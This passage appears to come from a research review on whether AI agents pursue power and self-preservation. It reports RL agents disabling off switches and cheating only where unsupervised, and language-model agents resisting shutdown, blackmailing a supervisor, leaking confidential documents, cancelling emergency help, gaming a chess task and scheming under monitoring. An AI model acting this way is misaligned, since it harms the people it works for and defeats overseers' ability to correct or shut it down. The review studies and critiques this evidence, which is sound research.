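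If one option allows everything that another does and something more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a destroyed agent can't affect anything, and a surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing. An agent may therefore accept some risk to survive or to gain power. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option includes everything the other allows.

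Counting options is less reliable in those cases. In one of Tarsney's examples, outcome 3 has probability 1/6 whatever the agent does. If the agent goes up, outcomes 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/2 and 1/3. If it goes down, it can choose to make them 1/3 and 1/2, or 1/6 and 2/3. Going down offers more choice, but the agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. With no information about its goals, it is equally likely to go either way.

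Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent can choose one of two abilities:

- It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each.
- It can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving the others with 1/12 each.

An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and a tenth at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 11/12 from making a good one more likely. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 gets 1/9 from ruling out a bad outcome and 1/4 from making the good one more likely. To predict which ability an agent will choose, we need to know whether many outcomes satisfy it or only a few.

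The problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome it likes with near certainty. Such power would help with nearly every goal. Tarsney adds that the agent might still not seek power if its situation is already very good or if seeking power has serious downsides.

The shutdown example can show how much costs matter. Suppose all rewards are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, resisting shutdown works with probability q, and a failed attempt leaves the agent with a reward of 0 for good. With k end states, a very patient agent will resist for

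q × k/(k + 1)

of draws. With nine end states this is 0.45 if resistance works half of the time, and 0.09 if it works one time in ten. With a vast number of end states and almost certain success it approaches 1. So the same counting method predicts that few weak agents will resist and that nearly all overwhelmingly powerful ones will, as long as the symmetric draws are a fair model of their goals.

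In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. They all have absolute power over the order at the same time. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open the question of when gaining power would require disempowering others.

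### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Tarsney's counterexamples concern the mathematics, and a better proof couldn't avoid them without assuming something about the agent's goals. Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs of Turner and colleagues, but he objects to what people infer from them about trained systems, especially the conclusion that such systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

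He argues that the theorems address the wrong claim. They show that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, but a system can avoid shutdown without trying to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their definition of power covers any improvement in an agent's ability to achieve its goals, including a goal such as saving the whales. Keeping options open can also be harmless. In one of their examples, a robot crossing a room tends to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

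Another of Thorstad's objections is about how we divide the world into states. Suppose designers add a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If there are 90 such states, nine ordinary end states and one shutdown state, symmetric draws make Dreamland optimal for 90% of reward functions. If this prediction is right, adding Dreamland is a very easy way to make AI systems safe. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but that means giving up the symmetric draws that produced the original result.

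The reply seems right, and it corresponds to the last row of the table, where extra end states make no difference. A defender of the theorems could add that goals are more likely to distinguish between outcomes in the outside world than between ways of counting sheep. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about which goals agents will have, and the theorems were supposed to show what follows without such an assumption.

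Thorstad's deepest objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by reassigning its values. In his example, he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of reassignments that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, a system that accepts shutdown doesn't necessarily have its values by luck. In his 2024 paper he argues that theorems that leave out the designers' choices show at most that designers need to use some judgement.

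How much this objection matters depends on how tightly training determines a system's values. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer it by counting only reward functions that fit the training data. But they give all of these functions equal weight, and training may strongly favour some of them. For example, a language model that never faced shutdown in training was still trained on a lot of text about why people switch machines off, and its values about shutdown may come from that text.

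## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch

Experimenters build every causal link in a small simulated world, so they can tell whether an agent finds a particular one. An agent trained there from scratch starts with no knowledge, instructions or values. Its eventual behavior depends on the reward, the world and the learning algorithm, the procedure that changes the policy after each experience. Changing only the algorithm can change which links the agent uses.

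### Incentives that some learners miss

Exploiting a causal link can improve an agent's score even if its learning algorithm would never learn to do so, however long training lasted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call such an incentive hidden and warn that changing the algorithm can reveal it. They focus mainly on systems that change their own future inputs. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better, or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict.

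One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays each round against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The experimenters wanted a myopic agent, one that maximises only its current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. An agent that mostly cooperates is using an unintended link from its present action to its future reward.

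A simple learner trained on immediate reward almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and the worst-scoring fifth are regularly replaced with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still trained only on immediate reward, and the rewards stayed the same. But when the population was large and the copying frequent, the learners often cooperated. The outer loop had a similar effect in a prediction task, where learners sacrificed accuracy on one number to make another easier to predict later.

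Cooperation persisted partly because the outer loop compares learners after several steps, by which time cooperators are benefiting from their earlier cooperation. But it also persisted when the program copied learners after every step. To explain this, Krueger and colleagues imagine five cooperators, each earning 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the program copies it over one of the others. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original earns −1/2. If we keep following the same rules, both defectors then earn −1/2 while the cooperators still earn 0, so the program begins replacing defectors with cooperators. A few steps later all five cooperate again.

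The outer loop favors cooperation without any part of the process predicting the future. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperators tend to be in situations with high reward, and the outer loop selects them for that reward.

The same correlation can mislead a single myopic learner. Q-learning keeps an estimated value for each action, which in this test was the average reward that had followed that action. An agent that defects for a while and then cooperates for a while will mostly have recorded −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the experimenters gave it an invented memory of a bad defection and started it in the state that follows cooperation. Without this setup it always learned to defect, so the result is weak evidence about Q-learning in general.

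Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then improves the next occupant's reward instead of its own, so the outer loop no longer favours it. In both tests, context swapping reduced the behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

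In a simulated news recommender, showing an article raised a user's interest in similar ones, and users who found the articles interesting came back more often. The users changed under any recommender, but with population-based training they changed faster and their interests moved further. Population-based training increased the change only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and reduced it below that level. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. This fits the idea that capability matters, though the evidence comes from one crude model of readers. Context swapping had no significant effect on the amount of change. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it suits this setting badly because the copies drift apart, so the best recommendations for one group of users may be wrong for another.

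### Learning to avoid interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half of the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot gets no reward for the trip. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting. The interruptions give the robot an incentive to stay indoors that its designers did not intend, even though they chose the right rewards for the task.

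Whether it learns to stay indoors depends on how it updates its estimates. Let Q(s, a) be its estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s. After earning a reward r and arriving in state s′, the robot moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target. Two standard algorithms use different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ actually taken

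If the robot records a shutdown as an action that the operator forced on it, Q-learning still values going outside according to the best action available there, which is carrying a box. Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually followed, which is a shutdown on half of the trips, so the robot learns to avoid going out.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that even after many interruptions the agent comes to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a modified version is, in which the learning target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action imposed on it. They also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. So an agent can be extremely good at its task without learning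 to resist interruption.

These proofs cover agents that keep trying every action, and those for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that every state can be reached from every other. The proofs therefore apply to pauses but not to permanent shutdown, as is also true of the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible.

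In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the theory to other kinds of interference and tested the algorithms. In one grid world, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and the corrected form of Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to disable it. An evolution strategy tries variations on a whole policy and favours those that earn more total reward.

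Whether a learning algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether its update includes their effect on later reward. Earlier experimenters had suspected that Q-learning ignores interruptions because it can learn about one policy while following another. That can't be the reason, because the corrected form of Sarsa also ignores them, and it learns about the policy it is following.

An agent that ignores interference with its actions can also fail to avoid harmful interference. In another grid world, a bottle of whisky on the path gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random. Agents using the two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while those using the two that disabled the switch avoided it. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the desired behaviour in both environments by choosing which actions the agent records. If the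 agent records the move it chose instead of the random move that replaced it, Q-learning treats the effect of the whisky as part of the environment and learns to avoid the bottle. But the designer has to know in advance which kinds of interference the agent should take into account.

### Exploiting a link without reasoning

The evolution strategy also found a more surprising link. In this environment, an agent performs a task either in a simulation or in reality, and a flaw in the reward makes cheating pay more than completing the task:

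- In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and cheating earns 1.
- In reality, completing it earns 2 and cheating earns 3.
- When the agent goes to reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which earns −3.

The agent has a one-in-ten chance of ending up at the place it did not choose. The average rewards below follow from these rules. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its runs.

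| Algorithm | Place chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and corrected Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Cheats | 2.7 |

A policy that chose reality and completed the task everywhere would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for a system that cooperates until it can safely stop. They consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable, despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

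The evolution strategy didn't need any idea of what a supervisor is. Suppose a policy chooses reality and always tries to cheat there, and let p be the probability that it cheats in the simulation. Its average reward is

0.9 × [3(1 − p) − 3p] + 0.1p = 2.7 − 5.3p

If a random variation lowers p slightly, the average reward rises slightly, and the search favours that variation. Enough such steps bring p to zero. Natural selection can similarly camouflage a moth that knows nothing about birds. The final policy exploits the link between good behaviour in the simulation and freedom in reality, but no part of the algorithm has represented that link.

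Other unintended links need even less structure. Orseau and Armstrong cite an agent that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. In the off-switch world, the agent was rewarded for reaching the goal, and disabling the switch let it do so more often. An experimenter can't tell from the final behaviour alone whether an agent found such a link by trial and error or by reasoning about what would help.

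The two routes differ in which links they can find. Trial and error finds a link only if the search tries a policy that already uses the link, at least partly, and scores better for it. An agent choosing among four moves at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular sequence of ten moves, so it may never find a link that yields reward only after the whole sequence.

The difference would matter if the supervisor ran the policy 1,000 times and intervened after a single instance of cheating. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.4 would then have practically no effect on how often the supervisor intervened, and it would slightly reduce the reward from occasional visits to the simulation. A search that relied on small variations would therefore have no signal leading it to lower p. An agent that could work out what the check depended on could set p to 0 directly.

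### Planning in agents without a built-in model

An agent trained by trial and error, without a built-in model of its environment, may learn to reason about means rather than only form habits. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve.

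They define planning as forming possible sequences of future actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers called linear probes on the network's internal activity. For each square on the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that received only the board, which suggests that the network had computed this information itself.

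When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the network first traced an obvious route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the experimenters made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate over those steps.

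Reading a plan from the network's activity doesn't show that the agent uses it, so the researchers also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. Then they added patterns from the probes to the network's activity, marking the short route as "never" and pointing the first step towards the long one. When they edited the agent's walking route, it solved the level the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. When they edited a box's route, it did so in 56% to 81% of cases. Random patterns of similar size produced the long route in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for a box's route. Some of the effect therefore comes from simply disturbing the network, but most of it depends on the content of the edit.

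This is good evidence of means-end reasoning in a system that nobody designed to plan. Turner limited his argument that training doesn't produce reward optimizers to model-free methods, but a network trained by such a method can still learn to look ahead. However, the plans that Bush and colleagues decoded were about boxes and squares, not reward, so they don't contradict his view of what trained agents pursue. The researchers found similar signs in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. As they acknowledge, it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

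### Learning causes from other people's actions

Imitation learning trains a system to copy recorded actions instead of rewarding it for its own, so the system can't discover causal links by trying them during training. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of what can go wrong, in which a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that copies the driver may mistake this effect of braking for its cause and learn to brake when the light is on. It then matches the records very well but fails to brake for a pedestrian on the road, because the light is off until someone brakes.

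De Haan and colleagues tested how access to the previous action affects imitation learning on two control problems and three Atari games. They trained pairs of otherwise identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one network in each pair also received the previous action as input. That network needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never performed as well. In Pong, it predicted the expert's recorded moves more accurately than the other network but scored lower when it played.

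They found the same pattern in other researchers' results from a realistic driving game. A network given the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without them, but it drove worse, covering about half the distance (145 against 269) with more collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

De Haan and colleagues largely solved the problem by letting a network act in the world. They trained it to treat any subset of its inputs as the causes of the expert's actions, ran it with different subsets, and favoured those that earned more reward. On the two simple control tasks, this identified the true causes after tens of attempts.

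Later researchers kept finding causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues added the misleading input to their simplified tests by hand, but considers an imitator's copying of its own previous action a widespread form of the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes similar confusion in reward functions that robots learned from people's preferences, even with large numbers of comparisons. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people look to guide an imitator, still calls causal confusion a common problem.

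*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a system trained only on records can learn to use causal links, if the records include experiments and the system can later run its own. The environment had five variables, A to E, with new causal relationships in every episode. The agent could first set each variable and watch what happened to the others. Then it received an instruction to make one variable as large as possible.

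The agent learned only by imitating an expert who experimented and then acted on the results. In the training episodes, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the hardest test episodes, setting D was the best way to raise E. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward, so it had used its own experiments to discover a link that never appeared in its training data. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In follow-up tests, agents needed to intervene in the new episodes rather than just watch.

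Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model trained only to predict text, could also apply such strategies to new cases, but it needed a prompt containing a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning.

The imitators in de Haan's study had to infer which features of a scene caused an expert's actions, and they could not test their guesses. Lampinen and colleagues instead gave their agents many demonstrations of how to find out what causes what, so the agents didn't have to invent experimentation themselves. A system that has learned this strategy can discover causal links during use that it never found by trial and error in training. Removing every example of a link from the training data would therefore not guarantee that the system stays ignorant of it. For example, a coding agent that had never seen that editing a test can make it pass could edit one, run the suite and see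 the result.

### What small environments leave out

Krueger and colleagues deliberately made their tests so simple that a learner would act on any incentive its algorithm could detect. That makes the tests useful for comparing algorithms, but it also means the failure rates can't predict how often an agent would find a causal link in a software project, where the useful action might be one of millions.

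Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, write that human environments, unlike small worlds, are open-ended, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do or see. People cope by forming new causal models on the spot and applying what they know about one object to similar ones. Lange and Kording also observe that many organisms do well with little ability to reason from an internal model, and that planning with such a model is most useful to generalists. An agent in a small world therefore probably has less to gain from reasoning than a general system.

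The proofs about interruption are also hard to extend to large systems. They assume the agent stores a separate estimate for every combination of state and action. A neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so training on one can change what it does in another. If a network has also learned to plan, its plans might take interruptions into account, even though the update rule would ignore them if the estimates were stored in a table.

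A language-model agent can also know about many links from text before it acts. The agents in the reward-learning experiments had to discover everything from their own experience, so those experiments can't show how such knowledge affects the search for links. Those agents had no instructions to obey and no other values that might outweigh the reward, so if they used an unintended link, this shows that they found it and that it increased their reward, but not whether an agent told to leave the link alone would have used it.

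## Staged tests of language-model agents

Researchers test how language-model agents act on their instructions, trained habits and knowledge from text by running a model many times through an invented situation, such as a job at a fictional company. The situation contains an unintended causal link that would help the agent reach a goal. Because the researchers write the whole situation, they can change one detail, run the test again and compare how often the agent uses the link.

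A high rate in a single version tells us little about the cause. A model that prevents its own shutdown may be trying to finish its task, or it may value survival for its own sake. It may have misunderstood its instructions, or it may be acting out one of the many stories about computers that won't let anyone switch them off. If the behaviour is a means to a goal in the agent's instructions, we should find that

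1. it becomes more common when the link helps the goal more,
2. it becomes less common when the instructions clearly forbid it, and
3. it disappears when it would serve no goal.

The third check resembles the test by Ward and colleagues, in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent still acts. The second check works differently, because forbidding the agent to use the link doesn't make the link less useful. But an agent that took its goal from its instructions should also take limits from them. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would have a reason to resist shutdown whatever its instructions, even with no work left to do. None of these checks can rule out role-play, since a model playing a character with a goal will do whatever would help that character.

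### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, a US group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer it was running on would shut down. It could allow the shutdown or use its access to the computer to prevent it and carry on with the problems. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

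Palisade then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". With it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted. Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model can't finish the problems if it lets the computer shut down. Palisade wrote four clearer versions, and resistance became less common, but OpenAI's codex-mini still resisted in 47% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. An independent rerun, BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, found a rate of about 15% for o4-mini under similar wording. The rerun confirms that the behaviour occurs, but with only 100 runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 23%.

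Several of Palisade's results are hard to explain by means-end reasoning or by a wish to survive. Models resisted shutdown more often when Palisade moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the developer's, although OpenAI trains its models to give developers priority. More time to reason made no noticeable difference to most models, but it more than doubled o4-mini's rate of resistance. When Palisade asked the models to explain their behavior, they often said they needed to finish the task. Some claimed they had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when their instructions said the opposite, so these explanations are weak evidence of why they resisted.

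*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a larger study of thirteen models by Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

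### What clearer instructions removed

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, built a similar test in 2025 to find out why models resist. They used a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model went straight ahead with the step that it knew would trigger the shutdown. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version:

| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
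| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The second and third rows show that Gemini resisted less as the instructions became clearer. The last row comes close to the third check, because resisting shutdown no longer helps with a task that is already finished. If Gemini strongly valued survival for its own sake, it should have resisted when the experimenters threatened to wipe it, but it did not. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs under the clearest instructions. (Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%, and in 500 runs with about 0.6%.)

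When Gemini did not follow the instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it had to complete its task or at least avoid losing its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models did not know which instruction mattered more, and that the test provides little evidence of a drive to survive.

One of Palisade's results does suggest a motive beyond finishing the task. When Palisade warned models that they would "never run again" after the shutdown, every model it tested resisted substantially more. An ordinary shutdown would also have stopped the maths, so this warning shouldn't matter to an agent that only wants to solve the problems. But Palisade thinks the models probably recognised the warning as fiction. In the discussion of *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, one commenter rewrote the instructions so that, once the shutdown notice arrived, a model would earn the points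 by accepting it, and the same kind of warning then made no appreciable difference. The commenter concluded that these models act as if someone were about to grade the current task.

The remaining disagreement is partly about wording. In their own test, the DeepMind researchers also found Palisade's prompts less effective than the prompts that explained how to comply. Thorstad emphasises that most of the resistance under clear instructions came from one model, Grok 4, and thinks the results for the other twelve may be evidence against widespread resistance. He also notes that this was a single task in which nothing harmful would have happened. Palisade is concerned that some models disobeyed a clear instruction and that nobody can fully explain why. In its October 2025 update, quoted by TRT World, Palisade calls the lack of robust explanations "not ideal".

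Both groups think the models were largely trying to complete their tasks, so they disagree about the cause much less than press reports of a "survival drive" suggest. Palisade's researchers wrote in their post that they did not find such a drive a good explanation for most of what they saw.

Some defenders of the DeepMind interpretation distinguish a model that resists shutdown for the sake of its current task from one that wants to survive in every situation. They argue that if only the first kind exists, people can control it by stating its goals and limits clearly. Critics answer that the first kind is what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. An agent can resist shutdown without a lasting desire to survive if it can work out in each new task that shutdown would get in the way.

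The tests support the critics' description of the behaviour, since task completion explains most of it. They also support the defenders' claim that a clear instruction can outweigh task completion. But an instruction about shutdown covers only one instrumental link, and developers will struggle to write instructions for the others if they can't list them.

### A goal, a threat, or both

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Although the researchers had not suggested blackmail, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The researchers aimed to show that such situations exist, not to estimate how often they arise.

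The basic scenario combined two pressures. The model's instructions told it to serve American interests while the company was turning towards a global strategy, and the company was about to replace the model. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, an independent rerun with smaller models, separated the two and found these rates of blackmail:

| Version | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
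|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict and replacement threat | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Goal conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replacement threat only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Means-end reasoning predicts this pattern, because blackmail serves the model's goal only when the company is about to replace the model and abandon that goal. If no replacement is planned, there is nothing for blackmail to prevent. A replacement would presumably continue the same work when there is no goal conflict, so preventing it would do little for the goal. A strong wish to survive would have produced blackmail in the third row as well.

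The original results with larger models were less clear. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum post on these experiments, models sometimes resorted to blackmail when replacement was the only threat. This is consistent with a preference for survival, but also with a model acting out a familiar story. The post adds that blackmail continued when Anthropic put explicit safety warnings in the instructions. So the behaviour did not reliably pass the second or third check.

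Another of Anthropic's tests shows that an assigned goal can be enough to make a model leak confidential documents, even when the model faces no threat. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes a version in which an apparent competitor asked the model for the company's confidential plans. Leaking them would advance the model's goal, such as promoting American industry. The experimenters made clear that the model would not be punished or replaced for refusing, and that leaking would not improve its standing. All 16 models leaked documents at least some of the time.

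Blackmail can serve the goal only by preventing the agent's replacement, so it is useless unless the agent faces replacement, whereas leaking serves the goal directly. This explains why a goal conflict alone could lead to leaks in one test but no blackmail in another, although the two tests also used different models.

In the most extreme scenario, the executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a dangerously hot server room, and the model could cancel the call for emergency help. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Claude Opus 4 cancelled it in 65% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 22%. Both pressures were present in those runs, so the rates can't show which of them mattered. Willison calls the scenario "particularly contrived", and a model might well have noticed this.

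In the rerun with smaller models, even the model that used blackmail most often did so in only a minority of its responses. According to the rerun's analysis, the models differed mainly in whether they were willing to use the opportunity, not in whether they saw it. The information condition was therefore easy to meet, as expected when the incriminating email and the shutdown plan are both in the inbox. These tests provide much less evidence about whether an agent would find a link among many ordinary emails.

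The strength of the assigned goal also matters. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study from March 2026 that attributed earlier findings of blackmail and similar behaviour largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared. The first check predicts this result if these phrases led the models to give the goal more weight. The researchers also noted that businesses almost never write such prompts, so the rates in these tests are a poor guide to ordinary use.

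### Changing the costs and alternatives

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues, also at Palisade, told models to win against a powerful chess engine. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1 often interfered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the experimenters told them that normal play would not work.

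For those two models, information that the intended route would fail made the unintended one more attractive, as the first check requires. But that information may also have sounded like permission to try something else. A better comparison would change only the opponent's strength. An agent that cheats because it can't otherwise win should stop cheating when it faces an engine it can beat.

An experiment with audits varied the cost of using a link. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* put three frontier models in the blackmail scenario and told them the probability of an audit, which ranged from 0 to 0.95. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose, and the models discussed the probability more in their reasoning. Suppose that avoiding replacement is worth G to the agent's goal, and that an audit would discover the blackmail and cost it C instead. If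 p is the probability of an audit, blackmail pays only if

(1 − p) × G > p × C.

If G and C are equal, blackmail is worthwhile only when p is below 0.5. A model that weighs consequences should therefore use blackmail less as p rises, and the tested models roughly did. But a 95% chance of an audit also makes it obvious that the company would disapprove, and some models may have responded to that rather than to the probability itself.

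*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes 400 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools at work. It defines scheming as secretly pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. Every scenario has a harmless short-term task that the agent should be able to complete without scheming. The experimenters vary the scenarios by adding a long-term goal, a threat, hints about what to do or a warning that someone is watching.

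Without added pressure or a long-term goal, a monitoring model classified 22% to 32% of runs as scheming. Adding pressure, such as the threat of replacement, raised that rate by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. Adding a long-term goal raised it to 74% for o1, 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 79% for Qwen3-32B and 81% for Qwen3-8B.

This seems to be strong evidence that agents exploit causal links to reach their goals, but the goals included self-preservation and gaining influence. According to the argument for instrumental convergence, an agent would adopt these as a means to another goal. Here the agents were given them in the prompt, so they had to find a way to pursue them but didn't have to work out that survival would be useful. The runs that added only pressure test that reasoning more directly, and they showed a much smaller effect. The scoring also counts pursuit of a long-term goal beyond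 the immediate task towards a verdict of scheming, so assigning such a goal makes this verdict more likely almost by definition.

Ruan and colleagues' comparison of the monitor's verdicts with human judgements also provides no evidence that the monitor can recognise an innocent run. They report an accuracy of 83.03%, a precision of 83.03% and a recall of 100%. Precision is the share of runs the monitor labelled as scheming that people also judged to be scheming, and recall is the share of runs people judged to be scheming that the monitor caught. With perfect recall, accuracy and precision can be equal at 83% only if the monitor labelled every run in the sample as scheming, including the 17% that people judged innocent. Some of the scheming it found in runs without a goal may therefore be false alarms.

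Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one of four models had schemed during a trial with a long-term goal and a hint, so the scenarios are not a random sample of office work. Their comparisons between versions are more informative than the rates. All five models they compared were well behind the frontier by the time the results appeared, so newer models may respond differently.

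Hints affected models differently. Given a goal and a light hint, the two Qwen models schemed in about 99% of runs. Detailed hints raised the rate from 77% to 96% for o4-mini and from 71% to 98% for o1, but only from 63% to 69% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A hint gives the agent information about a link, and it may also suggest that the person giving the instructions wants the agent to use it. Either could explain the increases for the two OpenAI models. Since Claude received the same hints, something other than a lack of information probably kept its rate down.

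o4-mini, o1 and Claude schemed about five percentage points more often when told that someone was monitoring their actions but not their thoughts. With about 400 runs per model, a difference of this size in any one model could be chance, but a rise in all three is more suggestive. Ruan and colleagues suggest that mentioning the monitor may prompt more deliberate strategy. Unlike the blackmail test, which stated the probability of an audit, this test gave no probability that anyone would check, so the monitoring may have seemed less of a risk to the agents.

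### Protecting other models

Means-end reasoning about an assigned goal does not explain why models protect one another. Kahn describes an experiment in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz asked one model to evaluate another or to manage the files that contained it. If the first model did the task honestly, the other would be shut down. Nobody told the first model to prevent the shutdown, and the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal.

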